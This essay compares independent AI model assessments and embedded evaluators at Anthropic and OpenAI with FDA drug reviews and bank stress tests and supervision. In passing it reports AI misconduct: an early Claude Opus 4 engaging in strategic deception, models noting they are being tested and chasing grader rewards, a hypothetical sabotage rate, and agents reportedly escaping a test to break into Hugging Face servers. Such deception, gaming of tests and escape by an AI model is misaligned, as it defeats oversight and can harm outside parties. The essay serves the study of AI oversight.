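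There is good evidence that drug regulators rush, but whether this harms patients is more disputed. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut reviews from 10–12 months to 1–2 months for companies whose products serve national priorities. The scheme combines this very short deadline with intensive contact, since companies have to submit part of the application early and the FDA promised them closer communication throughout.

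### Vioxx and the power to order a change

The FDA's legal powers also shape its negotiations, as they did with Merck over its painkiller Vioxx. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among those taking Vioxx than among those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might protect the heart. The FDA wanted the results on the label, but it could not dictate the wording once a drug was on sale. It could ask Merck to add them or try to remove Vioxx from the market, a drastic step against a medicine that helped many people.

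The talks lasted more than a year. The new label of April 2002 described the heart attacks under "Precautions" rather than under the more prominent "Warnings". Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the US Senate in 2005 that the agency had to negotiate such wording with the company. By then Merck had withdrawn Vioxx, after a further trial in 2004 confirmed the danger.

Merck had little to lose by disagreeing, because it could keep selling Vioxx under the old label, whereas a company with an unapproved drug can't sell it until the talks are over. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 reduced this difference. If the FDA learns of a serious new risk, it can notify the company, which then has 30 days to propose new label wording or explain why none is needed. The two sides normally have another 30 days to talk, after which the FDA can order the change and seek fines if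 the company ignores the order. A company can still show that the FDA has made a mistake, but it gains much less by stalling. The law also let the agency require safeguards such as laboratory monitoring or a central register of patients. Psychiatric Times discussed these safeguards alongside the research on deadlines.

An outside AI assessor's position is more like the FDA's with Vioxx, which was already on sale, than with a new drug that needs approval. The developer can release the model on schedule whether or not the two sides agree. Delay hurts only the assessor, whose findings become less useful once the public has the model.

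### Scope, days and versions in AI testing

Developers decide which risks an outside assessor looks at, though they may leave the method open. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to a particular ability. The task was narrower for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. OpenAI had run experiments to learn whether criminals could retrain the models to make them dangerous, and it asked assessors to review these instead of running new ones. It argued that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiments. The assessors spent several weeks on the review, and their comments led OpenAI to change the experiments. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest, which is a better record than the FDA kept of its dealings with Biogen. But an assessor who only reviews someone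 else's experiments is less likely to discover a danger that the experiments weren't designed to find.

Evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it wrote that it had relatively little time and used only simple software around the model, and that more effort would probably have produced better scores. The complaint has persisted since that early case. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that METR, Apollo Research and US government testers lack the time and access for rigorous work.

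In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo first received a version of the model less than two weeks before its release. The model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, so good behaviour in the tests was little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo thought designing better experiments would take too long.

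An assessor can gain time by testing an early version, but the developer may change the model afterwards. In 2025, Apollo Research found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any leading model it had studied before, and advised against releasing that version. The early test gave Anthropic time to act on the warning, and it trained the model further before release. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists what Apollo tested for each release but includes no later assessment of Opus 4, so Apollo's published result describes a version that the public never used.

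OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo seem to have improved during 2026. Apollo tested near-final versions of GPT-5.3-Codex in February and GPT-5.4 in March. For GPT-5.5, in April, it had a version representative of the final one and could compare it with earlier versions, and it made a similar comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Seeing several versions helps an assessor notice whether an unwanted behavior is becoming more or less common during training, although Apollo's list doesn't include how many days it had with any of them.

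### Is the final version too late?

Apollo has pointed out that outside assessors often used to receive the final version of a model only shortly before launch, when a worrying result would threaten the release date. A problem that an assessor finds early in training is much easier to fix.

There is also a scientific reason to start earlier. In July 2026 Apollo reported that the kind of training developers use on their commercial models makes the models more inclined to seek whatever they believe their grader rewards. Such a model could behave well in a final test because it had learned what testers want to see. An assessor who can examine the training as well as the finished model has a better chance of telling whether the model is behaving well only for the test.

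Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders assess training runs. The assessor would study confidential details of the training and publish only its conclusion, so the developer could support a safety claim without revealing secrets. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training than an outsider could learn, but argues that detecting scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims of its own) takes a different kind of expertise, which one organisation could build up and use at several companies. This would work only if such assessments became normal practice. Apollo also has a commercial interest in the idea because it charges for its work, and readers would have to trust much of the assessment without being able to check it. The point about timing is still sound, because assessors who work inside a company could follow training as it happens. They would, however, face the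 same risk as the FDA officials who worked so closely with Biogen.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has suggested testing a model at several points in its life rather than only before release. An assessor would test it when it first outperforms earlier models during training, after a major update, and when outside advances make it more capable. A short testing window before release would then matter less, because the assessor would already know the model and could continue testing afterwards.

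### Hasty tests and softened findings

A rushed assessor can produce a weak finding without conceding anything to the developer. Suppose a model sabotages its work once in every 1,000 attempts. An assessor with time for 300 attempts has about a 26 percent chance of seeing this at least once, while one with time for 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. If neither saw any sabotage, both could honestly report that they had found no evidence of it, but the first report would be much weaker.

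METR's report on o3 was of this kind. METR stated the limits of its test and warned that the scores might be too low. The report would have become a softened finding if METR had agreed to remove that warning, or to write that o3 lacked an ability when METR had only failed to find it in the time available.

A developer that allows little time for testing can weaken a finding without asking for any edits, because the assessor would have had different evidence with more time. The developer may not intend this, since launch dates also depend on competitors and customers. Readers can't detect this problem by asking whether the assessor would have published the same words if the developer had no power over it, because a hurried assessor might well have chosen the same words for the evidence it had. To judge a reassuring result, they need to know how many days the assessor had, which version it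 tested and how many attempts it made.

Haste can also make assessors more likely to soften their findings. If the developer's comments arrive the day before the launch, the assessor may not have time to check them, and must then accept them, reject them or miss the date. Accepting them is the easiest way to keep the date and the relationship. An assessor can instead refuse to give a verdict, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. That kept a weak test from being taken as reassurance, but it didn't delay Anthropic's release of the model.

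## Disputing the test and appealing the result

After an assessor reaches a verdict, the tested party can still argue that the test was wrong. Bank stress tests offer the best record of such arguments. Regulators publish the results in billions of dollars, so outsiders can sometimes see how far a figure moved and ask why.

### From a recession on paper to a capital shortfall

A bank's capital is, roughly, what its owners would have left after the bank paid all its debts. It absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. Regulators compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.

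A bank stress test estimates what the bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets would be after a bad recession. The regulator writes a scenario with figures for unemployment, house prices and economic growth. A loss model then estimates the bank's losses on mortgages, credit cards and other assets in that scenario. The bank's capital at the end of the scenario is its starting capital minus those losses, plus the revenue it would still earn. If the resulting ratio is too low, the bank has to raise the missing capital as an extra buffer.

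Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $50 billion of capital, a ratio of 5 percent. In the scenario it loses $80 billion and earns $50 billion, which leaves it with $20 billion. If the minimum ratio is 4 percent, it needs $40 billion and is $20 billion short. If the bank persuades the regulator that it would earn $60 billion instead, the shortfall drops to $10 billion. Ignoring tax, a 20 percent increase in expected revenue halves the shortfall, because the shortfall is a small difference between much larger numbers. This gives the bank a good reason to argue about its expected revenue.

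### The American test of 2009

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators began testing the country's 19 largest banking companies, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, led the work. Its chairman described the process in a speech, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke, 2009). In early March each bank submitted its own estimates of losses and revenue. More than 150 examiners and analysts looked for missing information and overoptimistic assumptions, adjusted the estimates and checked them against their own statistical models.

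The regulators had given the banks a range of loss rates, such as 18 to 20 percent on credit cards in the harsher of two scenarios. A bank could use a different rate if it had supporting evidence. According to the Federal Reserve's report on the results, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), each bank needed to end 2010 with capital of at least 6 percent of risk-weighted assets, including at least 4 percent in common equity, the most dependable kind of capital. Nearly all the shortfalls were in common equity.

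The banks learned their initial results in late April, and the public saw the final ones on May 7. The *Wall Street Journal* article *Banks Won Concessions on Stress Tests* (Enrich, Fitzpatrick and Eckblad, 2009) reported two weeks of intense bargaining in between, with at least half the banks objecting. The table compares, in billions of dollars, the early figures that unnamed sources gave the newspaper with the Fed's official ones.

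| Bank | Early shortfall reported in the press | Official shortfall at end of 2008 | Official reduction for later events | Final shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | about 35 | 92.6 | 87.1 | 5.5 |
| Bank of America | more than 50 | 46.5 | 12.7 | 33.9 |
| Wells Fargo | not reported | 17.3 | 3.6 | 13.7 |

The banks' combined official shortfall fell from $185 billion to $74.6 billion. The reduction came from deals the banks had completed or contracted since December, and from first-quarter earnings above those assumed in the test.

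Citigroup accounts for most of the drop, but little of that can have come from the bargaining in late April. In February it had announced that it would exchange $58.1 billion of preferred stock, which didn't count towards the 4 percent requirement, for common stock, which did. Subtracting this from $92.6 billion leaves $34.5 billion, almost exactly the early figure in the press, so the unnamed sources may have been quoting a number that already included the exchange. Citigroup's executives then persuaded the Fed to count other pending transactions, which would explain most of the fall from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion.

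Counting a deal before it closes is a judgement call, because the deal may fail. Citigroup hadn't launched its share exchange when the results came out. But the government had agreed to convert its own Citigroup shares as part of the exchange, and a footnote to the results disclosed that the figure included the exchange.

Bank of America argued that the Fed had overestimated its losses, especially on mortgages, and underestimated its earnings. A spokesman attributed the lower final figure to first-quarter results and to regulators' errors, adding, "It wasn't lobbying." The chief executive, Kenneth Lewis, told reporters he would call the exchanges "us supplying information", according to American Banker's *1Q results soften hit for stress test banks*. But the early figure was at least $3.5 billion above the official starting figure, and the published results don't explain that difference,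 which may reflect the regulators' corrections of their errors. The bank was still complaining about the Fed's loss and income estimates on the day of the results, so the Fed evidently hadn't accepted all its arguments.

The talks with Wells Fargo were the angriest. Its chairman had called the tests "asinine", and officials worried that the bank might sue. The bank wanted the Fed to assume higher revenue, but its finance chief was still unhappy with the Fed's assumption afterwards, so the Fed seems to have refused. Some of the bank's $3.6 billion reduction may have come from an accounting rule change that April, which let banks assign higher values to hard-to-sell securities.

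Some changes were plainly corrections. SunTrust, a regional bank, found mathematical errors in the Fed's calculations, and other banks supplied details that removed double-counting. Not every late change helped the banks. PNC believed the day before publication that it needed no new capital, then learned that it was $600 million short.

The most likely concession appears in neither the published figures nor the official announcement. *Banks Can Reduce Capital Needs if Profits Higher* (Calculated Risk, 2009) quotes a *Financial Times* report that the government had assured banks they could raise less capital if their profits over the next six months beat the regulators' forecasts. Wells Fargo's chief executive said on the evening of the results that he expected such credit. The arrangement can be defended because unexpected profits do add to capital, but it gave banks a reason to report profits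 early.

Fed officials denied that they had negotiated the results. They told the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the bank rescue for Congress, that some newspapers had printed figures from before the adjustments, and that commentators had mistaken the later changes for bargaining. The panel couldn't confirm this, and wrote in *Stress Testing and Shoring Up Bank Capital* (2009) that it could not tell how much the April figures differed from the published ones. The Fed had also combined deals and earnings into a single adjustment for each bank, so outsiders couldn't separate the two.

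Regulators had their own reasons to prefer moderate numbers. Very large shortfalls might have frightened investors, and the Treasury had only about $100 billion left in its rescue fund. No public document shows that these concerns influenced any bank's result. Two professors who reviewed the method for the panel found it reasonable and conservative, but too opaque to replicate. The weakest assumption may have been the harsher scenario's average unemployment rate of 8.9 percent for 2009, which applied to every bank. The actual rate had already reached 9.4 percent by May.

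The test did lead banks to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve (2009), the ten banks with shortfalls had added more than $77 billion of common equity by November, slightly more than it had required in total.

### When banks bring their own models

European banks can influence the result more, because each one runs the official scenario through its own models. Supervisors compare each bank's figures with those from their own model and from other banks, and challenge any that look too optimistic.

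In the 2016 test, Deutsche Bank also benefited from a pending sale. It had agreed in December 2015 to sell its stake in the Chinese bank Hua Xia, but hadn't completed the sale by the test's cut-off date at the end of that year. The results included the proceeds anyway. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2016 that their inclusion raised Deutsche Bank's capital ratio in the harsh scenario from 7.4 to 7.8 percent. A footnote disclosed the treatment, which no other bank had received, even though others also had deals awaiting completion. The sale was genuine, so the higher ratio may have described the bank fairly. The objection is that the regulators made an exception for one bank, whereas the Fed's adjustments in 2009 covered deals at all the banks with shortfalls.

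A bank can also change its model before the test begins, so there is no exception for anyone to notice. Suppose its old model projected losses of €8 billion in the 2014 scenario and would have projected €12 billion for the same loans in the harsher 2016 scenario. If the bank reports €9 billion in 2016, the new model has lowered the projected losses by €3 billion.

In *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) looked for this pattern. They couldn't see the banks' models, so they estimated them from the published loss rates and scenarios. Banks that would have lost most from the new scenario had changed their models in the ways that reduced losses most. Without such changes, the banks' total projected credit losses would have been about 28 percent higher. At the ten banks that gained most, the savings averaged 15 percent of their highest-quality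 capital.

Greater accuracy does not seem to explain why the banks changed their models. The banks that changed their models most had been among the more accurate in 2014, and the models of stronger banks tended to get worse between the tests. Investors also seem to have doubted that the new models were better. When the results came out, the share prices of banks with more optimistic models rose more, but so did the cost of insuring against their default. This makes sense if investors expected the banks to be allowed to hold less capital, but not if they thought the loans had become safer.

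Kok (2018), in *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, questioned whether the evidence was strong enough. He reproduced the main result for banks in the euro area. But when he used the figures banks had submitted before supervisors challenged them, the pattern was stronger in two of four versions and statistically insignificant in the other two. More damagingly, the pattern depended on the choice of economic variables. When Kok counted only changes in how strongly losses responded to the economy, it disappeared under five alternative choices and clearly reversed under one of them. Both sides had some institutional interest in the answer, since Kok worked on stress-test models at the European Central Bank, while Niepmann and Stebunovs worked at the Federal Reserve and favoured the American method. Niepmann and Stebunovs's finding is plausible, and banks certainly had the motive, but the 28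 percent figure shouldn't carry much weight.

Arguing with supervisors may also make banks safer. A later study, *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2023), compared banks that took part in the 2016 test with banks that didn't. The tested banks afterwards reduced their credit risk relative to the others. The reduction was larger where supervisors had been more intrusive, as measured by the number, potential impact and duration of their exchanges with the bank. Higher capital requirements and public disclosure did not have a similar effect. Scrutiny reduced risk only at banks that already had a strong culture of managing it, so it may have the least effect at the banks where supervisors most need it. The study also didn't measure whether the published results were accurate, and long exchanges with supervisors could improve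 a bank's lending while still leaving its reported losses too low.

### A formal right to appeal

Since 2020 American banks have had a formal procedure for challenging their stress test results. The test now helps set each large bank's "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. A bank that disagrees has 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider, and the Fed has 30 days to answer.

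In 2020, five banks, including Goldman Sachs, asked the Fed to reconsider their capital buffers, and it refused them all. In August 2024 it lowered Goldman's buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 percent after accepting that certain past expenses were unlikely to recur. In September 2025 it lowered Morgan Stanley's from 5.1 to 4.3 percent, which reduced the capital the bank had to hold by $800 million for every $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

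In both cases the public could see the original and revised figures, and that the bank had asked for the change. In 2009 people had to rely on leaks for much of this information. A fixed deadline also stops either side from winning by exhausting the other. But only the bank can appeal, and no bank will complain that its buffer is too small, so appeals have the same one-sided effect that Antle and Nalebuff found in their model of audits.

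Banks have also wanted to see the Fed's models. In December 2024, industry groups sued the Fed, arguing that it could not set binding requirements with models it had never opened to public comment. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish the models in detail and take comments on major changes and on each year's scenarios. Fed governor Michael Barr voted against the plan and warned that it would weaken the test. In February 2026, the Fed decided to leave the buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected the comments.

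The banks' complaint is fair, because an error in a model can cost a bank billions and the bank can't point out errors in a model it isn't allowed to see. SunTrust found mistakes in 2009. Publishing the models would also let outside researchers look for errors that favour the banks.

If a regulator publishes its stress-test model, banks may learn to pass the test without becoming safer. For example, if the model underestimates losses on one kind of loan, banks can make more of those loans, and the test won't reflect the added risk. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams weigh this against a less obvious drawback of secrecy. A bank that doesn't know how the regulator will judge an investment may avoid it for fear of failing, even if the investment would benefit society. The regulator can reduce that fear by making a secret test easier, but in some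 circumstances revealing part of the model is still better.

AI assessors must decide how much of a test to show the developer. Sharing the exact questions could let the developer train its model to answer them without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. But a developer that knows nothing about the method can't find the assessor's mistakes, and may respond by making its model refuse harmless requests. An assessor could publish its method and scoring rules but keep the questions private until it has finished using them. The developer could then challenge the assessor's reasoning without being able to train its model on the questions.

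### Dispute routes in AI agreements

In Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, the assessor appeals to the company it is assessing, whereas a bank that appeals a stress test asks the assessor to reconsider. Transluce first takes disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to its contact person at OpenAI. It can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. If that fails, Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

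Direct access is valuable because an executive who had caused the dispute could otherwise keep it from the committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, so it can check whether a disputed passage is as sensitive as the company believes. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it belongs to the organisation being assessed, and the published terms include no outside arbitrator or deadline for a decision. An appeal that took as long as the Fed's 30 days would use up most of the six-week pilot.

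An assessor that loses an appeal can still tell the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's four-month pilot. This gives OpenAI a reason to settle reasonable complaints early, though readers who learn that OpenAI refused a request still won't know what the assessor would have found. Transluce's pilot was due to start only in early December 2026, so its appeal route has no track record yet.

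Anthropic used a less formal process when METR examined its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which assessed the risk that the model would secretly undermine people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes, in its process appendix, a shared Slack channel and comments in the draft, but no executive or committee to whom METR could appeal. Anthropic could veto the whole review. However, it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous and therefore harder for Anthropic to use.

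### When the developer revises its text

In the review of Claude Opus 4.6, comments went from the assessor to the developer, which is the less familiar direction. Anthropic sent METR a draft of its risk report on February 11, 2026. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and returned a draft review on February 25. Anthropic then revised its report and sent it back to METR on March 3. METR updated its review and submitted both versions to Anthropic for clearance the next day.

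The second review is milder than the first. METR removed two objections that it had rated significant, six minor ones, and one that it had already settled with Anthropic in private. Its overall conclusion stayed the same. METR was reviewing a revised document, and it listed each objection it had removed. A reader who didn't know this might suspect that Anthropic had pressed METR to drop its criticisms. With the list, readers can judge whether Anthropic's revision answered each objection. The Fed's single adjustment for each bank never allowed that kind of check.

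Other changes are harder to check. METR downgraded or withdrew some objections because Anthropic had privately given it information that the risk report doesn't contain. These changes probably corrected errors, since Anthropic supplied new facts and METR marked where this had happened. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement that the facts were good enough to justify the changes. During clearance, METR also reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and wrote that the lost detail didn't matter to its main conclusions.

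An assessor who helps to improve a report can become reluctant to criticise the result, as some FDA officials may have done after working with Biogen. Publishing only the second review would also have made Anthropic appear to have needed less correction than it did. METR (2026) advises readers to use the first review, which judges the report as Anthropic originally wrote it and so gives better evidence of how well the company assesses its own risks. The second review is more useful for judging the revised report. Claude Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for weeks by the time METR finished either review, so the exchange could improve the argument for the model's safety but not inform the decision to release it. METR hopes that future agreements will let a developer request redactions but not veto a review.

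## Placing assessors inside the company

METR worked from outside Anthropic when it reviewed the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff, can see evidence sooner and choose more of what they examine. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such assessors "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on other developers to do the same. He cited a precedent from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Banking supervisors have worked this way for decades, with mixed results.

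### Examiners with a desk at the bank

Resident examiners work full time on the premises of the largest American banks. Most come from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. They read internal risk reports, attend meetings and question staff. When an examiner finds a weakness, the agency discusses it internally, settles the wording and sends the bank a confidential letter about what to fix. Examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, and the bank can't remove them.

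An on-site examiner can learn of a problem long before it appears in the published accounts, but only by looking in the right place. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office, although the Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at the bank. A US Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had left the growing portfolio out of some of its regular reports to the agency, and that examiners had failed to follow up on breaches of risk limits that the reports did mention.

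Examiners may also come to see things as the bank does. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to work out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* drew on interviews with New York Fed staff. Some thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and so had been slow to look for problems or press for solutions. One said of colleagues stationed at a bank, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

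Beim also found that the New York Fed put too much weight on internal consensus. An examiner's finding had to satisfy several layers of colleagues, and its wording grew weaker before the bank saw it. Beim relied on opinions that supervisors gave after a disaster, when people were looking for an explanation, and he did not compare resident examiners with visiting ones. Still, the supervisors were criticising their own employer, which makes their account harder to dismiss.

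### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 to examine legal and compliance matters at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked the firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that Fed guidance called for. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding, she refused, and the Fed fired her in May 2012.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings. In a recorded meeting shortly before her dismissal, the senior Fed official at Goldman repeatedly urged her to drop her conclusion. Another recording concerned a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that the same official had called "legal but shady". After the examiners asked Goldman about the deal, one of them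 suggested reassuring Goldman that their questions were not a criticism, so that it would keep telling them about such deals. Examiners have a legal right to a bank's documents, but they also want managers to volunteer information that the documents leave out, and they can lose that cooperation more easily than their access to documents.

The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations about its supervision and said it based its staffing decisions on performance. The pressure on her could also have been legitimate, since Goldman had some written rules on conflicts and her superior may have sincerely thought that calling this "no policy" went too far. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in April 2014, ruling that the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover a complaint about advisory guidance, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. Neither court decided whether the Fed had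 softened a sound finding. Two months after the recordings came out, the Federal Reserve's board in Washington ordered a review of whether examiners' dissenting views reached senior officials.

### Moving the examiners out

The Comptroller of the Currency, Thomas Curry, asked senior supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review his agency. Their December 2013 report questioned whether examiners who spent all their time at one bank could stay objective and keep up with the rest of the industry. In response, the agency planned in 2014 to rotate examiners more and give a stronger role to experts who compare banks with one another. It later moved examiners from bank buildings to its own offices. The examiners kept their legal right to records, so the agency gave up some informal contact in return for more distance.

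Statistical studies support close supervision of banks, though they don't settle where examiners should work. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) used records of how Fed supervisors spent their time. The largest banks in each Fed district get more attention than similar banks in districts with bigger ones. The banks that got more attention made less risky loans, without lower profits or slower growth. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studied a regulator of savings institutions that lost many examiners when it moved a district office from Arkansas to Texas in 1983. Supervision in the district weakened for a time, and the institutions there took more risk.

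The best evidence on rotation comes from banking, where whole agencies take turns. Federal and state examiners alternate on a fixed schedule at many American banks with state charters. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and there was no sign that hopes of jobs at the banks made them lenient. A resident team could have a similar leaning without knowing it, and nobody would notice unless a second team examined the same company.

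### What Anthropic and OpenAI have opened

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR was starting work under the new arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic provides their desks and equipment. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions.

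Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between assessors' understanding of its systems and its own. It says assessors should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But a team working at Anthropic's desks on Anthropic's laptops does depend on it operationally, at least in the everyday sense. Better access also doesn't guarantee a clear answer. In its November assessment of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still unsure how to combine it.

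OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four assessors. Apollo, METR and Transluce had all tested OpenAI's models before. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the agreements' terms.

| Arrangement | People and time | What the developer has opened |
|---|---|---|
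| METR at Anthropic | Six people; Anthropic promised ongoing access | Most internal tools and systems that Anthropic's own risk-assessment team uses |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data and records; monitoring systems; some staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | For the first, saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run |
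| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside a model | Models' internal workings, mainly to monitor and debug training |

The six METR staff at Anthropic can look around, whereas OpenAI gives each assessor access to specific material for a specific question. JPMorgan's examiners missed trades that the bank had left out of its reports, and an assessor who works from selected records can miss things in the same way. Limiting access does reduce security risks, because every extra person with broad access could leak secrets or have a password stolen. METR will still be able to set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has chosen, the largest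 of its kind so far, and look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

Transluce can ask OpenAI to expand this access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report how any refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access early in 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while the terms of the fuller assessment are still open, which gives it a reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI.

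No law requires any of these programmes, whereas banks must accept their examiners. A developer could let a short pilot lapse without having to explain why. It could also end a longer programme, though ending Anthropic's would be more embarrassing because the company has told the public to expect ongoing access.

Goodfire is a special case because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but giving a developer useful technical help is different from judging whether its claims are true.

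### What employees tell the assessor

Talking with employees is one of the main benefits of working inside a company. But Apollo may publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

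Suppose an engineer mentions that a system for catching misbehaving models was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can look for a gap in the monitoring records and report any gap as its own finding. It can also ask OpenAI for an attestation. If Apollo can't access the records and OpenAI declines, readers may learn that OpenAI would not confirm a statement, without learning what the statement was.

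The rule protects accuracy, because an employee may be mistaken, joking or repeating a rumour. For facts recorded in a computer system, it may be only a minor restriction. It matters more for things that nobody writes down, such as whether a manager discouraged a safety test or whether staff felt free to delay a launch, because OpenAI then decides whether Apollo can publish the only available evidence. Even asking for an attestation could reveal who had spoken, since perhaps only three people knew about the weekend in question.

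OpenAI also controls some of the assessors' conversations with employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it has approved certain employees in advance to speak with them. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee could hardly report a concern this way without management knowing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally.

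### Sam Altman's pledge

On September 12, soon after Anthropic made its promise, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged to give independent assessors "employee-like access". The November programmes fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said talking to staff matters because "they help you find your blind spots."

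Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, answered that the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models, those that mattered most for checking its safety claims. A spokeswoman said the field had no standards yet for embedded assessment and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Those are fair reasons to begin with a pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised more than a pilot two months earlier.

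Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because it was voluntary and the assessors were credible, but he said it did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought OpenAI had plausibly met a different one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI mentioned the accord in its announcement but not Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that it was retreating from that stronger commitment. He hoped the pilot would lead OpenAI to fulfil it.

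In late September Apollo Research had asked for much more, arguing that meaningful outside testing required "employee-equivalent access" because some of the worst dangers arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Its main example was an incident that summer, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of the software company Hugging Face. Testing the final version of a model could not have caught it. A day later Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded assessments might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions.

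Apollo then accepted terms below its own standard and said so publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had described the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article also reported that researchers at Nightingale said Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer. One would expect Apollo to have a weak bargaining position, since it needs access only OpenAI can give. But Apollo had secured the right to explain the limits of its work and has been using that right, so if it reports in the spring that it found no sign of models undermining their developers, readers will know how little of OpenAI it was able to search.

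### Friends, housemates and funders

The METR team at Anthropic has far better access, but some doubt its independence. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. The first objection concerns personal relationships. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem. Accountants normally have to withdraw from auditing people they have dated or lived with, and Gyges believes METR might have to withdraw from judging Anthropic under the same rules.

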